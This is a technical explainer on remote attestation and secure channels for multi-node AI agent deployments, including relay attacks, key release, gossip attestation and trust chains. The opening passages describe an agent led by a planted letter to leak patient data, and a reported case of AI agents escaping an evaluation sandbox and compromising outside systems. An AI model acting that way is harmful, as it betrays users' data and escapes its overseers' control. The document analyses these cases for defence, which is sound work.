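The letter hasn't changed anything that the hardware checks cover. The processor is still running the approved code, which is passing text to the model as intended. A hash of the letter would also match, because the letter was among the records when the client encrypted them. Reloading the agent from its approved files wouldn't help, because it would read the same letter again.

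A stricter policy might have stopped the leak. Omega's rules can examine the contents of a tool call, so the client could block any query containing a patient number. Names and diagnoses are harder to recognise, particularly if the agent rewords them. The client could send all searches through a program that accepts only terms from a medical dictionary, which would block most names but also some legitimate searches. Attestation can show that the node loaded the policy or program, but somebody still has to write and test it.

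In this case a TRACE record would show a genuine TEE, the approved policy and a favourable verdict. If the software also kept a full transcript of the agent's tool calls, the client could find the queries there and identify the affected patients, but only after the search company had received the data.

OPAQUE (2026) promoted TRACE by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. This describes the problem fairly, and OPAQUE doesn't claim that TRACE would have prevented the attack. But its chief executive says that TRACE can "prove what they actually did", which the record format doesn't support.

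TRACE's reference software checks and records calls at the boundary between an agent and its tools. An agent that escapes its sandbox bypasses this boundary, so the transcript contains nothing about what it does next. The transcript's hash would still match, because a hash can reveal a changed entry but not an event that the software never recorded. If the people running an evaluation had deliberately relaxed the policy, the record would accurately show that the software had enforced the relaxed version.

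TRACE could have given investigators a reliable account of the policy in force and the tool calls before the escape, as long as the agents hadn't also taken over the software writing the record. Investigators would have needed evidence from outside the sandbox, such as network logs and the victim's records, to establish what happened after the escape.

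## Tying a report to a connection and to secret keys

A report can be genuine, new and correct in every field, yet come from a different machine from the one the client is talking to. Suppose the client wants to send records to a worker node. The operator directs the connection to an ordinary server and keeps the genuine node running behind it:

1. The client connects to the operator's server, believing it to be the worker, and sends a nonce.
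2. The server forwards the nonce to the worker.
3. The worker returns a signed report containing the nonce and the right launch measurement, and the server passes it to the client.
4. The report passes every check, so the client sends the records.
5. The server copies the records, forwards them to the worker and returns the worker's answer.

The client gets the right answer and no sign that anything is wrong. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

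### Putting a key in the report

Encrypted connections on the internet mostly use a protocol called TLS. In the opening exchange, or handshake, each side generates a one-time key pair and sends the public half. The two sides then use these key pairs to derive the keys that encrypt their data. The server also signs the handshake with a long-lived private key that matches its certificate, which shows that it is entitled to its name. An ordinary certificate contains nothing about TEEs, and operators often keep copies of the private key on several machines, so the operator's server may well have a valid certificate and the matching key.

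To prevent the relay, the TEE generates a key pair of its own, with private key sk and public key pk. It then requests a report whose free field contains:

d = H(pk, n)

Here n is the client's nonce and H is a hash function. The client recalculates d from the public key that the server used in the handshake. If the operator's server uses its own key, the values don't match. If it presents the worker's public key instead, it can't sign the handshake because it doesn't have sk.

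This works only if sk stays inside the TEE, which the report alone doesn't show. Anyone can hash a public key, so the free field could contain the hash of a key that the operator made outside the TEE. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) lists three further conditions: the TEE generated the key, the key never leaves the TEE, and the TLS software doesn't leak the connection's keys. The client has to verify these conditions from the code that the launch measurement identifies. It should also require the TLS software to run inside the TEE. If only sk is inside, the operator can run the rest of the handshake outside, get signatures from the TEE and read the traffic.

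A matching key also doesn't show where the machine is. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, 2026) treats showing the machine's location as a separate goal and proposes tying the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives each machine.

### If the signing key leaks

An attacker who obtains sk can make the relay attack work again. The attacker's server generates a one-time key, signs the handshake with sk and forwards the client's nonce to the genuine node. The node returns a new report naming pk, so the client's checks pass. But the client encrypts its data with keys derived from the attacker's one-time key, so the attacker can read it.

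How much damage a stolen key does depends on what the report is tied to. Gu, Chen and colleagues compare several designs, including RA-TLS, a common way of putting attestation into TLS certificates:

| Design | Private key the attacker must copy | Is the server's certificate key enough? | How long the copy is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with an outside certificate authority | Certificate key | Yes | As long as the key is in use |
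| Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service | Node's root key | No | Until the provider renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Node's request-decryption key | No | Until the provider renews it |
| TLS+RA, TLSLatch | One-time key of the current connection | No | That connection |

TLSLatch, built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, works without the modified TLS library that TLS+RA requires. A program in the confidential virtual machine watches for the one-time public key that the server sends and puts a hash of it in the report's free field. On the client's computer, another program lets the opening message out and holds back everything else until the report passes verification. The server-side program needs no secrets because the one-time public key is sent unencrypted, but it must never attest a key that didn't come from a connection in its own virtual machine.

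In tests, TLSLatch completed 1 KB requests in 57 to 66% less time than a gateway that wraps one encrypted connection inside another. The servers used confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, so performance on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP may differ. The security argument assumes that clients turn off session resumption, which lets a returning client skip part of the handshake. A batch mode checks many connections with one report, but only after the data has been sent, which is too late for confidential records.

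### The formal analysis of 2026

In 2026 Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet posted an analysis of attestation inside the TLS handshake, for traffic between agents and between agents and their orchestrator. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol's design for attacks, to test four values for the report's free field: the client's random number from the TLS handshake, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived early in the handshake, and a hash of the server's public key. They also tested three combinations of these values.

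Every option allowed a relay, as did products from Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI and Meta and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. The researchers say that a binding that includes the server's public key, such as d = H(pk, n), depends on the private key, sk, not leaking. For these designs, the analysis shows that attestation gives the client little protection once sk leaks, but not that an operator without sk can relay a report. This weakness is serious if many machines share the key.

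The researchers define three levels of binding, each of which implies the one below it:

- Level 1 ties the report to the secret that the two sides derive from their one-time keys.
- Level 2 ties it to the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages.
- Level 3 ties it to the key that encrypts the client's application data.

None of the designs reached level 1. The researchers doubt that attestation inside the handshake can reach level 3 without damaging TLS in other ways. This is plausible because the server sends its report before its last handshake message, and the two sides need that last message to derive the application keys.

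Cocos AI accepted the finding. Oina and Miladinovic write in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, on the company's blog, that its new design reaches level 2. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, collects the published vulnerabilities in this kind of attestation. The September 2026 revision has 14 entries, three of them critical. Some of the 14 may describe the same flaw, because each database issues its own numbers.

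### Inside the handshake or after it

The IETF is trying to standardise attested TLS, which combines the handshake with attestation. It chartered a working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) on 9 October 2025, according to the Internet Society's *New Working Groups*. The charter allows extensions to TLS but forbids changing its existing messages or how it derives keys. The group is considering two main proposals, which share four authors.

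Sheffer and colleagues put attestation inside the handshake. The server sends its report along with its certificate, and the report contains a value called the binder:

base = F(0, H(hello messages))

binder = F(base, H(pk))

F is a function that TLS normally uses to derive keys, and the formulas leave out some fixed labels. The hello messages are the first messages each side sends. Each contains a new random number, so the binder also serves as a nonce. The client calculates the binder itself and ends the connection if the report contains a different one.

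*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) has the server send its certificate and report over the encrypted connection after the handshake finishes, using an existing standard for proving identity on an open connection. Usama and Tiru (2026), who co-wrote the draft, explain that values exported from the connection tie these messages to it. A relay involves two connections with different secrets, so a message made for one fails on the other.

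Sheffer and colleagues claim that their binder prevents relays. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered* (2026) disputes this because the binder contains no shared secret. All its inputs are public, so an attacker can calculate the binder for its own connection, but it still needs a genuine TEE to sign that value. If the TLS software runs outside the TEE, the operator can request the signature. If it runs inside and requests reports only for its own handshakes, the attack looks much harder, but this protection depends on software the client has to check. The proposal for attestation after the handshake avoids this objection, although its formal analysis was still unfinished in March 2026.

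Attesting after the handshake also gives the server more privacy, because it can first ask the client to prove its identity. A server that attests during the handshake lets any client that connects collect details of the server's hardware and firmware before proving who it is.

Handling attestation entirely within the handshake can save a round trip (one message in each direction). *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) argues that this saving is usually too small to matter. It cites a test by the engineer Markus Rudy on Edgeless Systems' software, in which setting up the connection and producing the report took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD and 1,020 on Intel. Checking the Intel report took another 340 milliseconds. Opening a plain network connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds.

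This was one quick experiment, and Sardar is an author of the rival proposal. But even if the figures are far off, an extra round trip would hardly matter between sixteen nodes in one data centre, though it matters more between continents. Attesting after the handshake doesn't make the report faster to produce, and the client must still wait for attestation to succeed before sending anything confidential.

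At 1.36 seconds per connection, an agent that opened a new connection for each of 1,000 tool calls would spend about 23 minutes on attestation. Keeping connections open avoids most of this under either proposal, as does reusing an attestation result under the passport model, which Sheffer and colleagues also support. Attestation inside the handshake is harder to deploy because the major TLS libraries have to add it. Rudy also found that slow checks caused timeouts and that TLS error messages contained too little information to explain a failure. Attestation after the handshake needs no change to the TLS library, but something has to stop the application from sending data before the check passes. Yaroslav Rosomakho, another participant, suggested a separate layer to do this.

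A report made during the handshake can't cover a model or tool that an agent loads an hour later. Attestation after the handshake can be repeated on an open connection. In the July revision of the in-handshake draft, the method for renewing a report was still undecided, with reconnecting among several options. Mihalcea's use cases include an agent that must present new evidence before making a payment or running a privileged command.

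For a 72-hour mission, attestation after the handshake seems better, mainly because of renewal. But neither proposal is a standard. As of October 2026, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed only Mihalcea's use cases as a working-group document. Both protocol proposals were still individual drafts, last revised on 19 and 20 September. Progress may be slow. The minutes in the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* record that only 7 of the 26 people who answered a poll at a March meeting had read the latest in-handshake draft.

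### Load balancers and proxies

Suppose the mission has several copies of a model server and a load balancer that shares requests among them. Many load balancers end the TLS connection themselves, read the request and open a second connection to a server. *Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies* (Ritz, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two connections have different handshakes, so a report tied to one doesn't match the other. A worker that checks the binding properly will reject the connection. If it skips that check, it may accept a genuine report while the load balancer reads its prompts.

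The simplest solution is passthrough, in which the load balancer forwards the encrypted data without decrypting it. The load balancer then can't use a request's contents to choose a server. A new connection may also reach a different model server, which has its own key, so the worker can't reuse its verdict on the previous server.

Alternatively, the worker can encrypt each request with a key that belongs to the model server's TEE and send the result through the load balancer's ordinary TLS connection. Alibaba Cloud's service works this way. The load balancer can read where the request is going but not what it contains. The drawback is that everything has to be encrypted twice.

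Ritz and colleagues propose a way to stop a cooperative proxy from reading a connection's traffic after the handshake. The client first obtains a signed document containing the server's public encryption key. During the handshake, the client and server exchange secret random numbers, encrypted so that the proxy can't read them. After the handshake, they mix these numbers into new traffic keys. The proxy can't calculate those keys, so it can only pass the data along. This avoids double encryption, but the proxy, client and server all need new software, and the proposal is a first draft from July 2026.

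### Releasing keys after a pass

The key to the client's records can't be in the launch image, because the operator can read the image before it starts. The client's key server therefore acts as a key broker, holding the key until a node passes attestation.

The same method can protect a company's model on a customer's machines. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from the vendor Confidential AI, describes a process in which the model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file. The owner gives the key to a broker, along with a policy naming the software that may receive it. The customer's model server sends its report to the broker, gets the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory. If the customer starts different software, or the same software with different settings, the broker doesn't release the key.

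Confidential AI uses Kubernetes, a popular system that runs containers across many machines in groups called pods. In its main setup, each node is one confidential virtual machine, and the launch measurement covers the software that starts pods but not the pods themselves. Two pods on a node therefore have the same launch measurement even if one serves a model and the other runs an attacker's program. A broker that checked only the measurement would give either pod the other's keys.

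Normally, Kubernetes' central management software tells the broker which pod is which. Confidential AI assumes that this software may be hostile, so measured code on the node must establish the pod's identity and put it in the report's free field. In the sixteen-node mission, the same issue arises if a node runs both an agent and a tool server. The client must either identify each program separately or accept that any program on the node can obtain all the node's keys.

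### Short-lived credentials

Checking a full report on every connection between nodes is slow, so workload identity systems issue credentials that programs can show instead. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, which gives each program a name and a certificate or token to prove it. SPIRE, the software most often used with SPIFFE, issues these credentials after identifying first the node and then the program running on it.

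SPIRE doesn't require a TEE, and some of its methods for identifying a node rely on trusting the cloud provider. A client who distrusts the operator has to configure SPIRE to issue credentials to a node only after its hardware report passes, and has to run the issuing server somewhere the operator can't control. The client also has to solve the pod problem, because SPIRE normally relies on the node's own kernel or Kubernetes software to identify which program is requesting a credential.

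Certificates are safer than tokens for this purpose. A thief can use a copied token until it expires, but can't use a certificate without its private key, which can stay in the TEE. Either kind of credential can become out of date before it expires. If a certificate lasts an hour and someone takes over the node a minute after receiving it, other nodes will accept it for another 59 minutes. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk but increase the load on the issuing server. At one certificate per node per hour, the mission needs 1,152 over 72 hours, which the server can easily handle.

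### One node, from start-up to its first file

In the sixteen-node mission, a worker node could obtain its first record as follows:

1. The operator starts the client's image, which contains no secrets, and the processor records the launch measurement.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine generates a new key pair, sk and pk, in protected memory.
3. The node connects to the client's key server and checks the server's certificate against a copy in the launch image. Without this check, the operator could pose as the key server and give the node its own keys and false records.
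4. The verifier sends a nonce n through the key server.
5. The node collects reports R₁ to R₈ from its eight GPUs and calculates d = H(n, pk, R₁, …, R₈). It requests a processor report with d in the free field, then sends all nine reports and pk to the verifier.
6. The verifier checks the reports and recalculates d. If everything passes, it signs an attestation result that includes pk.
7. The key server encrypts the data key K with pk and sends the result to the node. It also issues a one-hour certificate for pk, which the node can show to other nodes.
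8. The node decrypts K with sk, fetches an encrypted record from the operator's storage and decrypts it in protected memory.

The operator could put its own server between the node and the key server. If the operator replaces pk with its own public key, d no longer matches. If it passes everything on unchanged, it can copy the encrypted K but can't decrypt it without sk. If the operator restarts the node, sk disappears with the protected memory, and the node has to begin again at step 1.

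The operator also controls the storage. Encryption that detects tampering prevents the operator from changing a record unnoticed, but not from supplying an older version encrypted with the same key. The client can send the hashes of the current records along with K, so that the node can reject any other version.

It would also be safer to use a separate key for each batch of records than a single K for all of them. In the earlier attack on the document reader, the worker already had the key to the records when the attacker took over at 10:00. With separate keys, the attacker would have obtained only the batches the worker had already unlocked, plus any it could request before a check failed and the key server stopped releasing keys.

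## Gathering reports from every machine

All sixteen nodes have to complete that start-up sequence before the mission can begin, and their results have to be combined. The client's verifier could check every node itself. The alternatives, designed mostly for much larger networks, move some of the checking to other machines, and the client then has to rely on their reports.

### Who checks whom

Here, one appraisal means checking one node: its processor report and its eight GPU reports.

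A central verifier makes 16 appraisals, covering 144 reports. Each node that passes gets a certificate to show the others. The client relies on its own verifier and the chip makers, but not on any node's appraisal of another. However, everything depends on that one verifier, and no node can join while it is down.

The client can instead run a coordinator in a TEE next to the nodes. The client gives the coordinator a manifest, a file that lists every role in the mission with its expected measurements and firmware versions. The coordinator checks the nodes against the manifest, so the client has to check only the coordinator. If the orchestrator's node also serves as the coordinator, it makes 15 appraisals and the client makes one. The coordinator's report has to cover a hash of the manifest, because the operator could otherwise supply a manifest that any node would match.

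This saves the client work, but an attacker who takes over the coordinator after launch can vouch for all sixteen nodes, and the coordinator's launch measurement will still be correct. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for connecting agents across the internet, limits the damage by keeping each agent's private key inside that agent's own trust boundary. Its coordinator, the Trusted Attestation Service, relays challenges, caches verification results and issues session tokens. An attacker who took over the service could issue false tokens but couldn't sign as one of the agents.

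Nodes can also check one another without a central party. This takes n² − n appraisals for n nodes, because both members of every pair have to check each other (Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues, 2025, *Careful Whisper*). Sixteen nodes need 240 appraisals, covering 2,160 reports, and a seventeenth node would add 32 appraisals. At the 1.36 seconds per Intel connection that Markus Rudy measured, a node that checked the other fifteen in turn would finish in about 20 seconds, plus the time for the GPUs. That is manageable for sixteen nodes, but 200 nodes would need 39,800 appraisals. A bigger drawback is that every node needs current reference values and a connection to the manufacturers' online services. The client also still has to get the results of these checks.

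### Passing results up a tree

Collective or swarm attestation protocols attest large groups of devices, often by arranging them in a tree. Kocaoğullar and colleagues summarise the main ones. In SEDA (2015), the verifier's request spreads from the root of the tree. Each device checks the devices directly below it, combines their results and passes them up, so the verifier receives a single report.

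SEDA's report gives only the number of devices that passed. If 15 out of 16 passed, the client would know that one node had failed, but not whether it was a search server or the orchestrator. SANA (2016) identifies the devices that failed and combines all the signatures into one, which takes the same time to check however many devices signed. Making these signatures is slow on small devices, though probably not on servers. SEDA and SANA both need every device to stay connected while the results travel up the tree.

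Other protocols give up the tree or add to it:

- DARPA (2016) has devices broadcast regular signed heartbeats, on the assumption that anyone tampering with a device's hardware has to take it offline for a while.
- SALAD (2018) spreads results by gossip, with each device passing on what it knows to its neighbours, but a central operator still defines the valid software and makes the final check.
- DIAT (2019) has each device check the devices it works with, and the number of checks still grows with the square of the network's size.
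- PASTA (2019) has each device check itself inside its own TEE. Devices that pass jointly sign the time and a list of participants. The token contains no evidence about anyone's software, so a reader can't apply a stricter standard later.

For the sixteen-node mission, a tree needs 16 appraisals, the same number as a central verifier. The nodes do 15 of them and the client does one. If each node has up to two others below it, the deepest node's result passes through four nodes on its way to the client. An attacker who controlled a node just below the root could hide failures in that node's branch, which can contain eight nodes. The tree saves the client 15 appraisals, but a server could do those in seconds. A tree makes more sense for thousands of cheap sensors on slow links.

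| Arrangement | Appraisals for 16 nodes | Made by the client | What else the client relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central verifier | 16 | 16 | Nothing |
| Attested coordinator | 16 | 1 | The coordinator, for every other node |
| Tree | 16 | 1 | Every node between the client and the one in question |
| Gossip | About 32 to 240 | None, unless it takes part | Every node that passed a verdict on |
| Every node checks every other | 240 | None, unless it takes part | Whichever nodes report the results |

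### Careful Whisper

Careful Whisper is a gossip protocol for networks with no owner, such as self-driving cars from several manufacturers. Each node keeps a list of nodes it trusts. Next to each name it records a "policy", which states the criteria that node met and can include an expiry time. When two nodes meet, the protocol runs in four parts:

1. **Connect.** The two TEEs open an encrypted channel. Each sends its identifier, the attestation methods it supports and a compact summary of its list.
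2. **Verify.** One node looks for the other in its own list.
3. **Attest.** If the other node isn't there, it has to pass ordinary remote attestation. The checking node then adds it to the list.
4. **Sync.** The node that has just passed, or was already on the list, sends the entries that the checking node seems to lack.

The two nodes then swap roles. If a newcomer appraises one node that already trusts nine others, it can add all ten to its list after that single appraisal. In the best case, nodes join one at a time, and each newcomer appraises one node and is appraised once, which takes about 2n appraisals in total, or 32 for sixteen nodes. In a badly fragmented network, the total can rise to n² − n.

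The compact summary is a Bloom filter, a row of m bits that all start at zero. To add an entry, a node hashes it k times and sets the bits at the k resulting positions to one. If any of an entry's positions still holds a zero, the entry is definitely not in the list. If they all hold ones, it probably is, but other entries may have set those bits. With n entries, the chance of this mistake is approximately:

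(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The paper uses 512 bits and three hashes. By this formula, the mistake rate is about 0.07% for 16 entries and 33% for 200. A mistake only causes one node to fail to pass on an entry the other lacks, and doesn't let a bad node in.

Kocaoğullar and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulator they wrote in Python. They used networks of 20, 50, 100 and 200 nodes, with five trials for each setting. A trial had 500 rounds, and in each round the simulator picked 100 linked pairs at random and let them interact. The links followed four patterns:

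| Pattern | Settings | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Each pair has a 5% chance of a link | A sparse random network |
| Watts–Strogatz | Four near neighbours, 10% of links rewired at random | Local clusters with a few shortcuts |
| Barabási–Albert | Each new node links to two existing ones, preferring those with many links | A few busy hubs |
| Complete | Every pair has a link | Ideal conditions |

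Trust spread to nearly every node in most settings. In the sparse random networks, particularly the small ones, it levelled off slightly below 90%. This is unsurprising, since nodes average fewer than one link each in a network with 20 nodes and a 5% chance of each link. Over a third of the nodes would have no links, unless the simulator discarded networks with unlinked nodes.

With 200 nodes, the protocol sent about 21.5 KiB per round, which includes the exchange of lists but not the attestation reports. The simulator took 0.158 seconds to compute each round, but this is a poor guide to the time on a real network, where producing one Intel report can take longer. A version without Bloom filters spread trust slightly faster, but its messages grew with the size of the network.

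The paper also compares gossip with direct checking, in which nodes trust only those they have checked themselves. Direct checking did much worse, partly because the simulation let nodes check only those they were linked to, so a node with four links could never check more than four others. In a data centre, where any node can contact any other, direct checking wouldn't face that limit.

In another test, attestation attempts failed at random. Trust kept spreading even when only 25% succeeded, because a node that missed one chance to check a peer could receive another node's result for that peer. This is good evidence that the protocol copes with dropped connections, but the evidence doesn't extend to attackers, because the protocol spreads passes but not failures. A node that has just rejected another could later accept it based on an older pass from a third node, until that pass expires.

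Gossip suits unmanaged networks whose members come and go. A central verifier is simpler and safer for the sixteen-node client, which chooses the members, can reach all of them and needs a definite answer about each one.

### What the bundle contains

Whoever collects the evidence has to deliver it in a form that others can check. For one round of the mission, a bundle could contain:

- the mission's name and the number of the round;
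- the membership list L, which gives each node's number, role and chip identifier;
- the client's nonce N, which is the same for every node;
- for each node, its public key and either its raw evidence or a verifier's result;
- the collector's signature over all of this.

The entries also need to be tied to the round and to one another. Node i can do this by requesting a processor report whose free field contains:

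dᵢ = H(N, H(L), i, pkᵢ, Rᵢ₁, …, Rᵢ₈)

This is the value each node used at start-up, with the hash of L and the node's number i added. The hash shows that all the nodes were working from the same list, and the number stops a collector from moving a report to another place in the bundle.

*ESAU* (2026), a protocol for small connected devices, uses an untrusted cloud server as a go-between. Every message carries two nonces, one from the server and one from the devices' owner, and each request has a time limit. A client who uses a coordinator could also require its own nonce in every report, so that the coordinator can't answer with reports it collected earlier.

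Raw evidence lets anyone with the reference values repeat the checks. It also reveals firmware versions and chip identifiers, which would help an attacker. A verifier's results are smaller and reveal less, but they show only what the verifier decided. They should come with the list of active checks that Spina and colleagues require. The collector's signature matters more for a bundle of results, because raw reports already carry signatures from the hardware. In either case, the collector's signature shows who assembled the bundle and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the contents are true.

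No standard bundle of evidence exists for showing compliance with regulations. Forough and colleagues examined the EU's AI Act and DORA, the EU's rules on the digital resilience of financial firms, and found that neither the regulatory guidance nor the research literature specifies what evidence to hand over. A regulated firm might need to show which model, tool policy and hardware were used to process its data, which steps stayed inside TEEs, and whether out-of-date evidence could undermine those claims. Repeating a check a year later would also require the certificates, revocation lists and reference values from the day of the original check.

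### Nesting reports in one token

The IETF's general format for attestation claims is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which it standardised in 2025 as RFC 9711. An EAT is a signed set of named values, such as a nonce, a device identifier and a debug status. One of these values, called "submods", can hold claims about other components. The standard allows three forms:

| Form | Who vouches for it | Use in the mission |
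|---|---|---|
| Plain claims | The signer of the outer token | A coordinator's own description of a node |
| Nested token | The component, with its own key | A node's or GPU's signed evidence |
| Hash of claims sent separately | The signer of the outer token | A long log that the client fetches only if needed |

A mission token could therefore contain sixteen node tokens, each containing eight GPU tokens. Nested tokens are the safest choice for the nodes, because a coordinator could falsify plain claims about them. Under RFC 9711, nested components don't inherit values from the outer token, so if the mission token contains the nonce but the node tokens don't, the client can't tell whether the coordinator has put old node tokens into a new mission token.

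Intel's and AMD's reports have their own binary formats, so a collector has to wrap them or send a verifier's results as EATs. NVIDIA's attestation service already returns EATs for its GPUs. The EAT format also doesn't define what a complete mission contains, so a token with fifteen nodes is as valid as one with sixteen unless the client has specified what to expect.

### Missing and repeated nodes

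Suppose the collector delivers fifteen good reports but none from the sixteenth node, a model server that never produced evidence. A verifier that accepts a bundle if every report in it passes will accept this one, and the workers will send their prompts to the unchecked server. The same verifier would also accept an empty bundle, since it contains no report that could fail.

Counting the reports isn't enough, because an operator with fifteen protected nodes could submit one node's report twice to make sixteen. Requiring sixteen different public keys would catch that, but the operator could then start two confidential virtual machines on one computer, each with its own key and a genuine report. The verifier can catch this by comparing the processors' chip identifiers.

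The client has to set the membership list before the round begins. The verifier then accepts the bundle only if it contains exactly one passing entry for each listed node and no others. A client renting machines may not know their chip identifiers in advance, but it can collect them in a first round, confirm that all sixteen differ, and sign the list. After that, the list should change only with the client's signature, for example when a new machine replaces a failed one.

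The list helps only if the nodes enforce it. An operator could leave the sixteen listed nodes unchanged and add a seventeenth machine posing as a tool server. The bundle would still be complete and valid, because the extra machine isn't on the list. To prevent this, each node has to refuse connections from any machine that can't show a certificate for a listed node.

Careful Whisper lets any node join in its open form, and any node from an authorised party join in its restricted form, so it has no fixed list of nodes. It mainly measures success by the average number of peers that each node trusts. This is reasonable for a changing network of cars, but knowing that the average node trusts 90% of the others isn't enough for a client to start a mission.

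### Sixteen passes but no common moment

Even a complete bundle may not show that all the nodes were sound at the same time. In this example, the client allows two minutes for replies:

| Time | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Runs the right image | Runs an altered image |
| 12:00:05 | Signs a report containing N, which passes | Runs the altered image |
| 12:00:10 | The operator shuts it down and loads an altered image | Runs the altered image |
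| 12:00:40 | Runs the altered image | The operator shuts it down and loads the right image |
| 12:01:10 | Runs the altered image | Signs a report containing N, which passes |

Both reports are genuine, contain the right nonce and arrive in time. But node A stopped running the right image at 12:00:10, and node B didn't start running the right one until 12:00:40, so there was no moment when both were sound. The nonce shows only that each node signed its report after the client issued N, not that both nodes were sound at the same time.

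*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) calls the time between the earliest and latest report in a round the inter-device TOCTOU window, and addresses it by having all the devices start attestation at the same time. The client in the mission can get most of the benefit by contacting all its nodes at once. If the verifier took the nodes in turn, at 1.36 seconds each, about 20 seconds would separate the first report from the last. A deadline of a few seconds would also defeat the swap in the table, because a confidential virtual machine takes longer than that to start. The deadline wouldn't necessarily stop malicious software that moved between running nodes.

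*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) avoids the need for synchronised reports. It uses devices that record when their software last changed, so each report covers a period instead of an instant. If node i was sound from time aᵢ to time bᵢ, all the nodes were sound together whenever the latest start comes before the earliest end:

max(a₁, …, aₙ) < min(b₁, …, bₙ)

If the periods don't overlap, the verifier knows that malware could have been moving from one device to another to avoid the checks.

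Intel's and AMD's reports don't include the time of the last change, but the client can get a similar result from two successive rounds. A node's key pair doesn't survive a restart, so if node i reports the same public key in both rounds, it ran continuously from the same launch image between its two reports. The client can use the times of the first and second reports as aᵢ and bᵢ. If every node finishes the first round before any node begins the second, the condition holds, and all sixteen nodes were running their approved images throughout the gap between the rounds.

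On TDX, the client can also compare the runtime registers in the two reports. Neither comparison detects an attack that only alters a running program's memory, so even sixteen reports signed at the same instant wouldn't rule out such an attack on one of the nodes.

### If A checks B and B checks C

Kocaoğullar and colleagues argue that if a client trusts the orchestrator and the orchestrator trusts a worker, the client can trust the worker without checking it. The client has attested the orchestrator, so it can rely on the orchestrator's report about the worker. This argument depends on their assumptions that attestation is enough to trust a TEE completely and that the code inside has no vulnerabilities. The second assumption isn't safe for software that reads outside documents and acts on a language model's output.

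Without those assumptions, A knows only that B started with approved software and that something with access to B's key says C passed. To conclude that C is sound, A also needs to know that:

- B's software checks evidence correctly, and nothing else on B can sign such statements;
- B's standard is at least as strict as A's (Careful Whisper passes on each node's policy so that others can compare);
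- nobody had taken over B when it checked C;
- C hasn't changed since.

Delays also add up along the chain. If A accepts statements from B that are up to an hour old, and B relies on checks of C that are up to an hour old, A could be trusting C because of a check made nearly two hours ago.

The safest course is for A to ask B to forward C's raw evidence. If that evidence contains A's nonce and C's public key, A can check it directly. The main reason to put raw evidence in the bundle is that A can then verify what C started with without relying on B's honesty. A still has to rely on B's honesty when B later tells C what to do.

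If B does have to vouch for C, A can at least require a signature from C. Careful Whisper describes an extension to limit attackers who break a TEE's hardware protection. In the basic protocol, such an attacker could add any node to its list of trusted nodes, and the false entry would spread. In the extension, each node that passes a check signs its own policy, so the attacker can still lie about the compromised node but can't fake a pass for a node it doesn't control. The signing keys come from a central key generator, which can refuse new keys to a node that should be excluded. Whoever runs the generator could impersonate any node, because the generator makes every node's private key.

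Forough and colleagues call this problem compound attestation. Existing frameworks are built mainly for one verifier checking one TEE. In a chain of agents, the user also needs to know whether each check was recent, whether anyone has withdrawn it since, and how much authority each agent passed on. They found no complete method for all of these together.

What an agent is allowed to do is a separate question from what code it runs. *AI Identity* explains that each handover should narrow what the next agent may do. If the orchestrator may read forty patients' records and gives a worker access to ten of them, the worker shouldn't be able to give a tool server access to an eleventh. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for granting such permissions online, works well for one handover but doesn't support chains of handovers. According to the same report, no standard for checking longer chains is in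 use.

BlockA2A and CrossGuard, the system that links Intel and AMD TEEs in different clouds, both try to solve this problem and keep their records on a blockchain. In BlockA2A, TEEs attest to the code, the blockchain records what the agents did, and small programs on the blockchain can withdraw an agent's permissions. Forough and colleagues credit BlockA2A with showing where messages came from, but only partly with showing that they are recent, and not with showing that the agents' code ran correctly.

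A blockchain makes it hard to change a record later, but it doesn't prevent someone from entering a false one. If CrossGuard's records contained raw evidence, anyone could repeat the check, but if they contained only verdicts, readers would have to trust whoever reached the verdicts. A shared ledger could be worthwhile for several companies that don't trust one another to keep the records. The sixteen-node client doesn't need one because it can keep its own signed log.

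*Sharing is caring* (2026) describes MICA, a system with policies and attestation that cover a whole chain of components whose owners don't trust one another. MICA aims to keep data confidential without requiring the client to trust the code inside each TEE. If it works as intended, A would need to know much less about C. The prototype adds what the paper calls modest overheads, but it runs on Arm's CCA, and the mission's nodes use Intel or AMD processors.

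### Who runs the verifier

Every arrangement relies on a verifier, and the client has to decide who runs it. Spina and colleagues want each piece of evidence labelled with the party the reader has to trust. Some evidence leads directly to the chip maker's root certificate, while other evidence depends on a checking service run by the cloud provider or the chip maker. A single node may combine these types. For example, the client might check the processor report directly but rely on NVIDIA's service for the GPU result.

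**The cloud provider** is the most convenient choice, and the draft framework treats it as normal for customers who rent virtual machines. By default, these customers accept all three kinds of evidence. A client who distrusts the operator can't rely on that default and needs the stricter policy the draft describes for highly regulated work, which accepts only evidence that leads directly to the chip maker's root.

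The client already has to trust the chip maker, because a dishonest one could build a weakness into the chip or certify false keys. Using the chip maker's service to check reports adds the risk that the service makes a mistake or goes offline, or that the company is pressured to approve a particular machine. The chip maker also learns when the client checks its machines and what firmware those machines run.

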